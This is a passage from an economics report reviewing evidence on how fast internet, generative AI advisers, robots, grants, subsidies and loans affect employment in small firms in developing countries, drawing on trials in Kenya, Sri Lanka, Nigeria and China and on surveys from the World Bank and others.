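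Around 2010, undersea cables brought much faster internet to Africa's coast. They reached different countries at different times, and only places on the network of land cables could benefit fully. Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, estimated the effect on jobs by comparing how employment changed in connected and unconnected places when a cable arrived.

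Suppose 60 per cent of adults have jobs both in places the cable will connect and in places it won't. After the cable lands, the share rises to 66 per cent in connected places and 63 per cent elsewhere. Half the rise in connected places would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is 3 percentage points. This method assumes that employment in the two kinds of place would have followed similar paths without the cable, but not that they started out equally rich.

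Hjort and Poulsen found large increases in employment, including among less educated people, in places that gained internet access across 12 countries. They found little or no sign that these places had taken jobs from unconnected ones, a possibility that weakens many of the district studies of robots. Most of the overall gain was in higher-skill occupations, but gains for people with little schooling were less concentrated there. Average incomes rose too.

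An earlier version, *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Skilled Job Creation in Africa*, covered 14 countries and reported that skilled jobs rose by more than unskilled jobs fell. The published version reports better outcomes for less educated workers. Both findings could be true, because a person with little schooling can move from an unskilled job to a more skilled one. Still, the difference between the versions is a reason for caution about who gained.

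In a 2024 comment on Hjort and Poulsen's paper, the economist David Roodman attributed the results largely to errors in placing survey data on the map and to the way the two defined a connected area. Their definition required more precise locations than nearly all the data provided. If a survey locates a household only to within a few kilometres, researchers cannot reliably tell whether it is inside the connected area. The study is therefore much weaker evidence than its original results suggested.

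Even if the original estimates are right, they may not describe what happens when an existing workshop goes online. In the countries with data on firms, Hjort and Poulsen found that new firms, higher productivity and more exporting all contributed to job creation. Some of the jobs may have been at businesses that did not exist before the cable arrived. A call centre that opens because of the cable adds jobs to its district, but a survey of established factories would miss them. That could help explain why connected Kenyan manufacturers had not grown faster than unconnected ones in the survey described earlier.

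The employment estimates also include any office jobs lost to software that arrived with fast internet, so they do not measure the effect of online selling alone.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 640 Kenyan business owners in 2023. They gave 322 owners free access to an AI adviser on WhatsApp, based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The other 318 received a standard business guide.

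The researchers had instructed the adviser to account for Kenyan conditions. If an owner asked how to raise money, for example, it would suggest relatives or a *chama*, an informal savings group, rather than venture capital. It answered each question with three to five suggestions.

The participants were not typical of small business owners in Kenya. The researchers recruited them through Facebook advertisements, and the median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. About half sold food or clothing. Before the trial, the participants' average profit was 19,550 shillings a month, or roughly $130.

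Owners sent the adviser 4,810 messages, about 15 for each person with access, although many were fragments such as "tell me more". One coffee vendor wanted to know how to refuse customers who asked for credit and then did not pay. Another owner asked how to add automatic payments and receipts to a website.

The table shows average results before the trial and over the two months or so after it began.

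| Monthly average (Kenyan shillings) | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, owners with the AI adviser | 19,010 | 25,987 | 37% |
| Profit, comparison group | 20,097 | 25,699 | 28% |
| Revenue, owners with the AI adviser | 41,134 | 54,832 | 33% |
| Revenue, comparison group | 40,781 | 51,392 | 26% |

Profits rose by 37 per cent among businesses that used the AI adviser and by 28 per cent among those without it. The difference could easily be chance, because results vary so much from one business to another. A survey of the AI users alone would have shown only the 37 per cent rise, and many of them might have credited the adviser for it.

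To reduce this noise, the researchers combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index and adjusted for each owner's earlier results. In the first version of the paper, from 2024, the estimated average effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.06 to 0.16. For monthly profit, that range would be very roughly a 7 per cent fall to a 17 per cent rise. The trial found no clear average effect, but it did not rule out a useful one.

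The average also combines different results for weaker and stronger businesses. According to the published article by Otis and colleagues, the adviser made owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median do nearly 10 per cent worse, while those who had been doing better may have gained more than 15 per cent. The evidence for the loss is stronger. If the adviser had no effect, a loss that large would arise by chance less than one time in 100, and a gain that large about seven times in 100.

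#### Similar advice, different choices

Otis and colleagues have changed their explanation for the split. In the 2024 version, they suggested that the weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. In the published article, they conclude that both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, which helped fund the research, weaker owners followed generic suggestions such as lowering prices and advertising, while stronger owners chose changes that suited their business. For example, the researchers contrast discounting with the more specific idea of renting out new gaming accessories.

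A discount can easily reduce a small firm's profit. Suppose a stall sells 100 meals at $1 each, and each costs 70 cents to make. A 10 per cent discount cuts the margin from 30 cents to 20, so the stall has to sell 150 meals to earn the same profit. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, it sells only about 117, and profit falls by 22 per cent. The owner is cooking more meals with less money to pay for help.

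This explanation fits the results, but it came from a search through owners' messages and descriptions of what they had changed, after survey questions about management, innovation, time use and technology had shown no consistent pattern. A more recent AI model might give better advice than the one used in 2023, or ask more about a business before suggesting a discount, but owners would still have to decide which suggestions to follow.

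#### What the gains could mean for jobs

The surveys that measured business performance asked about revenue and profit, not the number of workers, so the effect on employment is unknown. The gains were probably too small to pay for much hiring. Only about one owner in 20 earned more than 55,000 shillings a month before the trial, and a 15 per cent rise on that amount is about 8,000 shillings, or a little over $50. That might pay for part-time help, but it is less than the $80 monthly wage in the tailor's example.

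This calculation could understate hiring, because owners reported profit after paying their employees. If an owner spent all the extra earnings on an assistant, profit would not rise. But a stall that lost a tenth of its sales by following bad advice might have had to let someone go. Counting paid hours in both groups would show the effect on hiring better than any further analysis of profits.

### Start-ups that grew without more workers

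A newer trial that did look at labour, *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), studied 515 high-growth start-ups around the world. Every start-up received access to advanced AI models, credits to pay for using them and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business skills. Because all the firms had AI, the trial tested the value of knowing where to use it.

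Start-ups that studied the examples found 44 per cent more uses for AI, especially in product development and strategy. They completed 12 per cent more tasks and were 18 per cent more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the comparison group, but their demand for labour did not change and their demand for outside investment fell by 39.5 per cent.

One reason is that some of these firms used AI to automate the work itself. A field-services start-up rebuilt the jobs of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff as a series of AI programs. Another used AI to classify bids, check them against rules and set prices. It grew from nothing to $40,000 in revenue during the ten-week programme without hiring technical staff.

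The average may also misrepresent the typical start-up, since the largest gains were among the top tenth. For example, if one of ten start-ups earns $10,000 instead of $1,000 and the other nine still earn $1,000 each, average revenue is 1.9 times as high. The nine with unchanged revenue would not be expected to hire. The successful one might hire later, but perhaps not within ten weeks.

The trial gives reason not to assume that jobs will grow in proportion to revenue when firms use AI. It is less useful for predicting the effects in a Kenyan carpentry shop, which has fewer tasks that software can do and probably less chance of multiplying its sales.

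### Why the smallest businesses stay small

If many owners work alone because hiring a first employee is difficult or risky, a temporary wage subsidy could have lasting effects, because an owner who tries out an assistant at low cost might find the person worth keeping. De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2016), in *Labor Drops*, tested this by offering wage subsidies to randomly chosen microenterprises in Sri Lanka. J-PAL's *Does Additional Labor Benefit Microenterprises?* lists a sample of 1,533 firms and dates of 2008 to 2014.

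Owners hired more people while the subsidy lasted. But over 12 rounds of surveys, the last of them four years after the trial began, de Mel and colleagues found no lasting effect on employment. They found no effect on sales or profits during or after the subsidy, although subsidised firms were more likely to survive. They conclude that obstacles in the labour market do not explain why these owners work alone.

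Suppose an assistant helps the tailor earn an extra $50 a month but costs $80. With a $40 subsidy, the tailor gains $10 a month by hiring the assistant. When the subsidy ends, the tailor would lose $30 a month by keeping the assistant, so the job ends too. The Sri Lankan results may be even less favourable than this example, since sales did not detectably rise while the extra workers were there. The assistants may have done work the owners would otherwise have done themselves, giving the owners more free time.

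A digital tool could change this calculation if it brought in enough customers. In the tailor's case, the assistant's work would have to earn $30 a month more than before. A tool that brings in less than this may raise the owner's income, which would benefit a poor household, without changing the number of workers.

Owners who have enough work for an assistant may still hesitate to hire one. In the Kenyan trial, the owner of a small hotel told the AI adviser that stock kept disappearing and that the staff denied taking it. Such losses add to the cost of every employee, and they are hard to prevent when the owner is away buying supplies. Payment and stock-keeping apps could reduce these losses, and so lead to more hiring than their direct effect on sales would suggest. A trial could test this by comparing owners who already have employees with those who work alone.

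The Sri Lankan trial covered microenterprises, and a workshop with ten people may not face the same limits. The owner of a larger workshop already knows how to recruit and supervise workers, and a modest percentage rise in orders can create enough work for another full-time employee. If the current workers have no idle hours, the same app could lead the owner to hire when a tailor working alone would not.

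### Large grants and new jobs in Nigeria

McKenzie, who also worked on the Sri Lankan trial, found a very different result in Nigeria. In *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2017), he studied a national business plan competition that assigned $34 million in grants at random among applicants. Each winner received about $50,000, roughly 30 years of profit for the average owner in the Kenyan trial.

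Over five years, winners were more likely than other applicants to start a firm and to stay in business. They also had higher sales and profits and employed more people. Winning raised the chance of having a firm with ten or more workers by over 20 percentage points. Few policies have moved businesses so clearly from microenterprise to small-firm size.

A large grant can make an assistant's work more valuable, whereas the wage subsidy only made the assistant cheaper for a time. If the tailor has only one sewing machine, a second person mostly waits for a turn. With a second machine and enough cloth, the assistant might earn the business $120 a month instead of $50, and would be worth an $80 wage without a subsidy. The tailor would also have less reason to dismiss the assistant when the grant money ran out, because the machine would still be there.

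The people also differed, since the Nigerian applicants had entered a competition for growing businesses, while many microenterprise owners have no plans to grow. A $50,000 grant to a randomly chosen street trader might have created fewer jobs. A summary of the competition by IPA, a research organisation, describes how hard it is to tell people who could build a larger firm from those who run a business to get by. Random assignment showed the effect of the money only for applicants to this competition.

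Winners could spend their grants in many ways, so the trial does not isolate the effect of technology. Some may have bought labour-saving machines and still hired because the business was growing. The results show that lack of money can prevent hiring, but provide little evidence about whether a given machine adds or removes jobs.

Digital tools are far cheaper than grants. Otis and colleagues put the cost of the AI adviser at a few dollars per owner. Suppose it costs $5 and a $50,000 grant creates five lasting jobs, at $10,000 each. The adviser would match that if it created one job for every 2,000 owners who used it. A trial with 640 people could not detect an effect that small, so finding no clear effect on jobs would not prove that a cheap tool was a waste of money. However, the losses among weaker Kenyan owners are a reason not to give the adviser out indiscriminately.

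## Generative AI and jobs in small firms

Small firms in developing countries mostly use generative AI (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request) as a chatbot. Few have automated any part of their work with it, so probably few of their workers have lost jobs to it so far. The clearest losses are in advertised office jobs, especially at firms that work for foreign owners or customers. Employers expect to hire because of AI, but their sales would have to rise a lot for that to happen.

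### Chatbots and agents

For its *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank surveyed 1,355 firms in India, 777 in Nigeria, 603 in Mexico, 360 each in Kenya and Thailand, and 358 in Jordan. It also surveyed 392 in the United States for comparison. All were formal businesses in manufacturing, construction or services with at least five workers.

| Share of firms using AI, 2026 (%) | Six countries, 5–19 workers | Six countries, 20 or more | US, 5–19 workers | US, 20 or more |
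|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 17 | 27 | 24 | 51 |
| AI agents or process automation | 8 | 14 | 14 | 42 |

Small firms in the six countries are not far behind small American ones in chatbot use. If about half the American firms were small, the 24 per cent figure for small American firms would have a margin of error of around six percentage points, so the gap could be mostly chance. The gap between larger firms is much wider. The six-country averages give Jordan as much weight as India and hide big differences between countries. Firms in Kenya and Nigeria used AI about as much as American firms, while those in the other four countries used it less.

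A chatbot answers when asked, an AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself, and process automation builds AI into a routine such as invoicing. Suppose a furniture workshop gets 20 enquiries a day by message, and a clerk spends six minutes on each, or two hours a day. With a chatbot, the clerk gets a draft reply but still has to check the stock, correct the price and send the message. If that takes four minutes per enquiry, the clerk saves 40 minutes a day. An agent connected to the workshop's messages, price list and order book might deal with 16 of the enquiries alone. The clerk would handle the other four and perhaps spend 16 minutes checking the agent's work, saving 80 minutes a day.

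In a workshop where ten people work eight hours each, 80 minutes is less than 2 per cent of the day's labour. Saving that time would not eliminate anyone's job, and the clerk could use it to follow up old customers. But in a call centre where 200 people only answer enquiries, the same agent could remove two-thirds of the work. This kind of automation therefore threatens jobs most in firms that employ many people on one task, and few small firms do.

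The survey records whether a firm uses generative AI but not for how many hours, so a firm whose owner once asked a chatbot to translate a letter counts the same as one that uses a chatbot all day. The most common uses included summarising information, drafting and translating text, and dealing with customers. Only some of these tasks would have been a worker's job before.

Firms need little other technology to use chatbots. In Nigeria, 21 per cent of firms that kept their records mainly by hand were using AI in some form. Good management seems to matter more. Firms with above-median management practices were about 17 percentage points more likely to use AI, so a simple comparison of AI users with other firms would partly measure the effect of good management.

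The survey leaves out microenterprises, where most people in these countries work, and none of the six countries is a low-income one. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, got a different result for Africa when it surveyed more than 2,200 investor-backed companies in June 2025. According to the World Bank's *How AI travels*, about 40 per cent of these companies used AI, but the share was lowest in sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East. Across all regions, 64 per cent of technology companies used AI, compared with 16 per cent of the rest. Most small manufacturers resemble the non-technology companies, though few have professional investors.

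Any large effect of AI on employment should be easiest to see in rich countries. About 70 per cent of firms in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia use AI in some form, but NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that its effects on employment and productivity there are still small. Where one in six workshops uses a chatbot, the average effect is likely to be even smaller.

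### Jobs that AI could do or help with

Researchers estimate how many jobs AI could affect by scoring the tasks in each occupation, a measure called exposure. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) describes the index behind the World Bank's estimates. Its designers at the ILO and a Polish research institute started with nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations. They used experts' judgements, an AI model and a survey of 1,640 workers to score how feasible it would be for generative AI to do each task.

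An occupation's rating depends on the average score of its tasks and how much those scores vary. Suppose a data-entry clerk has four tasks that all score about 0.7 out of 1. AI could do most of the job, so the index would rate it as open to automation. A shop manager's tasks might score 0.7 for writing adverts, 0.6 for ordering stock, 0.2 for serving customers and 0.1 for unpacking boxes. AI could help with the first two, but the shop would still need someone to do the others.

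The World Bank estimates that AI could automate 4.5 per cent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. The shares of jobs that it could make more productive are much closer, at 16.2 and 18.7 per cent respectively (World Bank 2026, press release). Poorer countries have a smaller share of jobs at risk mainly because fewer of their workers are clerks or other office staff.

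Both percentages measure exposure, which is at best a rough guide to how much labour AI might save. They do not forecast job losses or gains, because they do not measure how far costs would fall or sales would rise. Employment could therefore fall even in the group that AI could make more productive.

Exposure also differs from use. According to the World Bank, internet users in high-income countries were 36 times more likely than those in low-income countries to use ChatGPT in 2025, although exposure was only about three times higher. Exposure scores cover today's tasks, not any new ones that AI creates, and they would rise if AI became good at physical work. In one World Bank scenario where AI rapidly gets better at physical work, more than half of employment in low- and middle-income countries is exposed by 2035.

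The same job title can also cover different work. An accounts clerk in Warsaw may spend the day in a spreadsheet, while one in Accra may also carry cash to the bank and file paper receipts. Gmyrek and colleagues used skills surveys from 46 countries to adjust for this, and estimated exposure fell in several poorer countries, including Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka. They conclude that standard measures overstate AI's likely impact in such places. But for many of the poorer countries, they estimated how much analytical work people did from how much they used computers. Those surveys date from 2012 to 2016, so the adjustment may partly reflect how scarce computers were then.

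### Job adverts since ChatGPT

The main evidence so far on how AI has affected hiring across countries comes from job adverts. Huang and colleagues, whose results the World Bank reports, studied adverts in 84 economies between 2021 and 2025. Their data cover 555 million online postings, according to AMRO (2026), an economic research organisation for East and Southeast Asia. They treated the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a sudden change and compared how postings then shifted for occupations that AI could more easily replace and for other occupations.

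Huang and colleagues found a strong negative effect in high-income countries, but the effect in low- and middle-income countries was much smaller and not statistically significant.

As in the study of fast internet in Africa, the method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways. This assumption is doubtful for programmers, because technology companies were cutting back after a pandemic hiring boom just as ChatGPT appeared. Some of the fall in rich countries may therefore have other causes.

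An average close to zero can include some large losses. In South Asia, AI reduced monthly job listings by about 20 per cent for the white-collar occupations most exposed to AI and easiest for it to replace. In India, entry-level workers lost the most. In China, postings also fell most for entry-level jobs, and for well-paid and highly educated workers in richer cities.

The World Bank also gives a much smaller figure for South Asia, a 1.6 per cent fall in postings. This is the estimated effect of moving from fairly low to fairly high exposure (from the 25th to the 75th percentile), based on data from 196,202 firms, whereas the 20 per cent figure applies only to the occupations at greatest risk.

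Postings fell more at affiliates of foreign multinationals and at suppliers to global value chains than at local firms, meaning firms based in South Asia with no foreign customers. The World Bank suggests that multinationals can easily move automated work between countries, and that local firms may have been slower to adopt AI. Weak demand abroad could also explain part of the pattern, since it would hit exporters first. In either case, a small firm that sells bookkeeping to British clients has more reason to worry than one that sells beds in its own town. However, the data don't compare small firms with large ones, since a local firm could be a large Indian bank.

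When job listings fall by 20 per cent, the number of jobs can fall by much less. Suppose a company employs ten clerks and normally advertises to replace the two who leave each year. If AI leads it to advertise 20 per cent fewer jobs, it hires an average of 1.6 clerks a year instead of two, so the number of clerks falls by 4 per cent in the first year. The people most affected are those applying for their first office job.

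Online job postings leave out most hiring by small firms. Workshop owners usually find new workers through relatives, neighbours or current staff, and informal businesses rarely have a reason to advertise online. Postings also don't show when an owner cuts an assistant's hours, or hires a cousin after a chatbot helps win an order. Unadvertised jobs are more often manual, so the fall in postings probably overstates the effect on total employment. It reflects the prospects of graduates looking for office work better than those of manual workers such as carpenters.

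Freelancers are an exception, because clients do advertise for them online. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a study of a large freelance platform where most demand comes from rich countries and most workers are in poorer ones. After ChatGPT's release, the number of positions outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 per cent on average and the value of contracts by 48 per cent. A translator in Nairobi who works alone can therefore lose orders to AI even if no Kenyan business adopts it. A few freelancers gained by moving to more complex work.

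AI also creates jobs that need new skills (a reinstatement effect). Job adverts that mention such skills have multiplied since 2023, but in early 2025 they were over five times more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones. In low- and middle-income countries, 40 per cent of these jobs in 2024 were for software developers, systems analysts and web developers, whom few workshops will hire.

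Between 2012 and 2023, the industries most exposed to generative AI increased their share of employment in low- and middle-income countries. This growth is not evidence that AI created jobs, because nearly all of that period came before ChatGPT. It shows that these countries were adding the kind of jobs that AI now threatens.

### What employers expect

Firms in the World Bank's survey expected to employ more people because of AI. American firms and firms in the six developing countries forecast average rises of 6 and 7 per cent over the next three years. Few expected to cut jobs.

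Firms in the developing countries also expected AI to raise their current workforce's output by 11 per cent. Together, the forecasts imply that AI will raise output by about 18 per cent, since 6 or 7 per cent more people would each produce 11 per cent more, and firms would have to find buyers for the extra goods.

Customers would have to be very responsive to price for firms to sell 18 per cent more. If wages are 60 per cent of costs and the AI is free, an 11 per cent rise in output per worker lowers the unit cost by about 6 per cent. Even if a firm passed the whole saving on to customers, it would need a price elasticity of demand of about 2.7 to sell that much more. A single workshop might manage this by taking customers from its neighbours, but they are forecasting the same increase. Exports, better products or faster service could bring in some of the extra sales, but they would have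 to do so at many firms at once.

The forecasts also come mostly from firms with little experience of AI. In the six countries, four out of five firms had not recently used a chatbot. Firms were very uncertain about output, with the average forecast ranging from a 2 per cent gain if AI develops slowly to a 21 per cent gain if it develops fast.

Forecasts also vary with who is surveyed. BABL AI's *New International Survey Finds 70% of Firms Using AI* reports that executives in the survey of firms in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia expected AI to reduce employment, while employees in a parallel survey expected a rise of 0.5 per cent over three years. The American firms in the World Bank's survey expected to hire. The samples differ, but if the results of two surveys differ even on the direction of change in the United States, neither is a reliable forecast for Nigeria.

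Headcounts from before and after a firm adopts AI, preferably with a comparison group, would be far more useful. The accelerator trial described earlier came closest to this, and its start-ups nearly doubled their revenue without needing more labour.

### Small AI and the warning of early disruption

The main argument that AI could create jobs in small firms is about cheap, simple tools. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) defines small AI as practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve specific local problems. Some run a small model on a phone without an internet connection. Others connect a basic phone to a large model by text message or voice call.

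Such tools are becoming cheaper to build. According to the World Bank, the smallest model roughly as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters (the internal numbers that store what a model has learned) in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. A model of the smaller size can run on a phone or laptop. Nuru, an existing tool, identifies crop disease from a photograph of a leaf and was more accurate than agricultural advisers.

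Generative AI could create jobs in a small business by supplying a skill that the owner lacks and cannot afford to hire, such as accounting or marketing. The business may then make better decisions, sell more and eventually need more people. Little labour is displaced, because nobody was doing the task before. The least certain step is whether the advice raises sales. In the Kenyan trial, an AI adviser may have helped owners who were already doing well, but it harmed the others.

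AI-based lending may be more promising for workshops that lack the money to expand. Lenders in Kenya and India use AI to assess borrowers without a formal credit history, based on their mobile payments or other digital records. The World Bank warns that these systems can exclude women, informal workers and others whose transactions leave few records, and that lenders may use them to push loans on vulnerable customers.

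The best evidence for small AI comes from education and health, where the World Bank cites gains in school mathematics, health knowledge and the diagnosis of disease. These gains are valuable, but they don't measure the effect on jobs. Tools for poor customers may also never earn back their cost, so some useful ones will exist only if governments or donors pay for them. Tools in African languages are one example, since even the largest models work much worse in those languages than in English.

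*Disruption without Dividend*, by Gmyrek and colleagues at the ILO and World Bank, argues that in poor countries the losses from AI could arrive before the gains, because people whose jobs it could automate usually have internet access, while many of those it could help do not. The ILO notes that the paper is a background study for the World Bank's own report, so the two institutions are not opposed.

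Some workers miss the gains AI could bring because they lack internet access. AI could help shop assistants manage stock and serve customers, but only 4.3 per cent of shop assistants in Guinea-Bissau have internet access, compared with nearly all in Poland. In Mali, 12 per cent of jobs are exposed to AI, but only about a tenth of the people in them are online. By contrast, in low-income countries, 72 per cent of graduates whose jobs AI could automate have internet access.

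The missing gains are mostly a problem in the poorest countries. Across the 49 countries in this part of the study, 85 per cent of the workers whom AI could help were already online. The figures for Mali and Guinea-Bissau come from 2021 household surveys, so access has probably improved since. In the World Bank's firm survey, 87 per cent of small firms already used text messages or messaging apps for business. The main obstacles that firms reported were a lack of knowledge and a lack of money to use AI well. A registered workshop in Kenya is therefore more likely to lack one of these than a connection.

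The prediction of fast displacement is also uncertain because it is based on whether workers are online, not on whether employers are automating. A small firm's only clerk may also answer the door, handle cash and chase late payments, so software that prepares invoices does not replace the clerk. Large offices and outsourcing companies can save much more by automating. The South Asian job adverts are consistent with this, since the fall in hiring is concentrated in office jobs exposed to AI and in internationally connected firms.

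In low-income countries, AI could automate less than 3 per cent of jobs, but these include many of the better-paid ones. Gmyrek and colleagues fear that poor countries may never develop the large numbers of office jobs that once gave women and young people in rich countries a way into good employment. Small firms could add to this shortage of office jobs without dismissing anyone. A workshop that grows from 10 people to 20 might once have hired a bookkeeper. If the owner does the accounts with an AI program instead, the workshop still creates jobs, but fewer of them are office jobs.

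## Jobs gained and lost outside the adopting firm

French and Spanish manufacturers that bought robots added jobs, while their competitors lost them. In France, competitors lost more jobs than the adopters gained. The net effect on domestic jobs looks better when adopters take sales from foreign firms. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect of automation in a developing country with informal competitors included, but a loan trial in China shows that small firms can grow almost entirely at their neighbours' expense. Robots in rich countries may also reduce or increase orders to suppliers in poorer ones.

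### How many sales can come from competitors

In the earlier example with a price elasticity of 4, a ten-worker shop bought a cutter and ended up with 11.17 workers. If it sold 100 beds a month before, it now sells 139.6 and needs 0.08 worker-months per bed instead of 0.1. Its competitors still need 0.1, so they lose one job for every ten beds a month that their customers buy from the adopter instead.

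The adopter's gain of 1.17 jobs is therefore enough to offset the loss of 11.7 beds by its competitors. That is about 29 per cent of its 39.6 extra beds. If it takes more than that from them, the market loses jobs:

change in jobs = 1.17 − 3.96 × share of extra sales taken from competitors

| Share taken from competitors | Adopter | Competitors | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.17 | 0 | +1.17 |
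| About 29% | +1.17 | −1.17 | 0 |
| 60% | +1.17 | −2.38 | −1.21 |
| All | +1.17 | −3.96 | −2.79 |

The share of a firm's extra sales that comes from competitors depends on how much total demand grows when prices fall. Suppose a shop sells 4 per cent more if it alone cuts its price by 1 per cent, but only 1.5 per cent more if every shop does the same. The other 2.5 points, roughly 60 per cent of the lone shop's extra sales, come from competitors. In this market, the shop hires one person and its competitors lose more than two.

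As in the earlier example of the ten workshops, beds take no work from other local carpenters if they are exported or sold to families who would not otherwise have bought one. The same is true of beds that a local hotel buys instead of imported ones. If at least 28 of the 39.6 extra beds are sold in these ways, the country's furniture industry keeps at least as many jobs as it had.

Informal competitors make the calculation less favourable. If they work by hand and need 0.2 worker-months for each bed, the adopter can take only about 15 per cent of its extra sales from them before total work in the market falls. But a carpenter working alone who loses a fifth of their orders will probably carry on and earn less, so a count of jobs would miss most of this loss.

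### Competitors' losses in France and Spain

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) measured job gains and losses in French manufacturing between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 of 55,390 firms bought robots, but those firms employed a fifth of the workers. Hours of work grew by about 11 per cent more at these firms than at comparable firms without robots.

To estimate the effect on competitors, the researchers compared firms that had the same main industry but sold different amounts in other industries, which exposed some to more competition from robot buyers. Where robot buyers' share of a firm's markets was 10 percentage points higher, the firm's employment was 2.5 per cent lower.

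In the estimates that give large firms more weight, employment at robot buyers grew by only 3.5 per cent. These firms had a fifth of the industry's jobs, so their growth adds 0.7 per cent to total industry employment. Losses at competitors subtract 3.9 per cent, for a net fall of 3.2 per cent. When Acemoglu and colleagues compare firms within broader industry groups, the net fall is about 1.2 per cent. Neither figure includes jobs that cheaper goods may have created in other industries.

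Only 37 of the 34,280 French firms with ten or fewer workers bought a robot, so almost all small firms were in the group that lost jobs when competitors adopted robots. But they may have lost less than large firms. A 10-percentage-point rise in competitors' adoption goes with a fall in employment of about 1 per cent when every firm counts equally, which makes small firms dominate the result, and 2.5 per cent when larger firms count for more. The two estimates' margins of error overlap, and the sample leaves out small firms that closed because it includes only firms that operated throughout the period.

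Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020), in *Robots and Firms*, found a similar pattern in a survey of Spanish manufacturers with at least ten workers between 1990 and 2016. Adopting robots raised a firm's output by 20 to 25 per cent within four years and its employment by about 10 per cent. Exports did not clearly rise as a share of adopters' sales, so many of the extra sales were probably in Spain. As robot users' share of an industry's sales rose from zero to half, firms without robots lost about 10 per cent of their jobs.

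The Spanish evidence is weaker for job losses than for job gains. When Koch and colleagues measured robot use by the number of robots in each industry instead of by robot users' sales, they couldn't distinguish the job losses at other firms from zero. They also found only weak evidence that more of these firms closed.

Both studies may also overstate the gains, because they compare adopters with firms that may be losing customers to them. In research on the Netherlands, Acemoglu (2025) also notes that firms that buy robots and firms that don't were often already following different trends.

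*Robots and Work*, a study of American plants between 2010 and 2022, also found about 15 per cent more employment at adopters and losses at other plants. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out within each industry. Competitors lost jobs in all three countries, but the size of their losses relative to the adopters' gains seems to vary.

### Taking sales from foreign firms

Another French study, *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2020), found that automation increased employment across whole industries. It used data from 1995 to 2017 and covered industrial equipment in general, not just robots. For firms that imported their machines, it used changes in foreign machine makers' productivity to separate the effect of automation from that of a boom.

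Aghion and colleagues found that a 10 per cent increase in automation raised a firm's employment by about 3.7 per cent and reduced employment at its competitors. In industries with above-average import competition, it still raised total industry employment by about 9 per cent. In other industries, they found no significant change in the total. They conclude that firms facing more import competition took much of their extra business from foreign producers, while firms in the other industries took it from each other.

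The two French studies may also disagree because only one of them counts firms that opened or closed. Aghion and colleagues' industry estimate falls from about 9 per cent to 6 per cent when they leave out these firms, as the robot study did. Robots may also replace more labour than the average machine does.

A policy change in India had similar effects. In 2006 the government made more small firms eligible for subsidies, and Rotemberg (2019), in *Equilibrium Effects of Firm Subsidies*, found that the newly eligible firms' sales grew by about 35 per cent. Competitors lost almost as much in sales as these firms gained for products that India traded little with other countries, but lost little for more heavily traded products.

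The Indian figures measure the effect of subsidies on sales, not of machines on jobs. But there is now evidence from a developing country, as well as a rich one, that trade protects domestic competitors. A workshop making bulky beds for a single town is probably closer to the first group of Indian products. It is more likely to add jobs to the market if the town already buys a lot of imported furniture.

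### Evidence from small firms in China

The French and Spanish figures may not apply to a Kenyan or Indian town. Many more households there have yet to buy manufactured furniture, so more of the workshop's new sales would come from first-time buyers and fewer from competitors. But competitors that work by hand need more labour per order, so each order they lose removes more work. Some informal carpenters may hardly compete with the workshop at all, because they repair old furniture or sell to people who could not afford its beds even after a price cut.

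A direct test would need to cover automation and both formal and informal firms. The closest evidence on small firms comes from *Indirect Effects of Access to Finance* (Cai and Szeidl, 2022), which reports a trial of loans with 3,173 shops and service firms in the Chinese province of Jiangxi. The firms had nine workers on average and operated in 78 markets, each a cluster of businesses like a mall or bazaar. A bank had introduced a loan that required no collateral. In 37 markets, loan officers visited 80 per cent of the firms every month to explain the loan and help them apply. In ten markets they visited half of the firms, and in 31 they visited none.

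Varying the share in this way made it possible to measure how helping a firm's competitors affected the firm. Being offered the loan raised a firm's sales by about 10 per cent, while having all its competitors offered the loan would lower them by about 9 per cent. In a market where 80 per cent of firms were offered the loan, sales would rise by about 3 per cent at those firms and fall by about 7 per cent at the rest. Comparing the two groups within that market would show a 10 per cent benefit, but average sales would rise by less than 1 per cent.

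Cai and Szeidl found that employment shifted between firms in a similar way. The loans did not lead firms to buy more equipment, so there is no reason to think they reduced the labour needed for each sale. A machine that moved the same sales between firms and also saved labour would probably have left the market with fewer jobs.

Customers benefited because firms with access to the loan lowered their prices and improved their service. Neighbouring shops that sold different things also gained, apparently because the extra customers browsed there too. A new furniture showroom could help the curtain shop next door but hurt a competing furniture shop down the street.

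Cai and Szeidl also cite McKenzie and Puerto's trial of business training for microenterprises in Kenya, which found no effect on competitors. They note, as one difference, that the Kenyan firms spent some of their extra earnings in the same market. A small firm does not always grow by taking business from its neighbours, so it would be a mistake to apply the Chinese figure everywhere.

### Suppliers, customers and local services

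The number of jobs suppliers gain depends on how much the whole market grows, which can be much less than the adopting firm grows. Suppose cutting the timber for one bed takes 0.03 worker-months at a sawmill. If all the workshop's 39.6 extra beds add to total sales, sawmills need 1.2 more workers, about as many as the workshop hired. If 60 per cent of those sales came from competitors, total bed production rises by only 16, and sawmills need about half a worker more.

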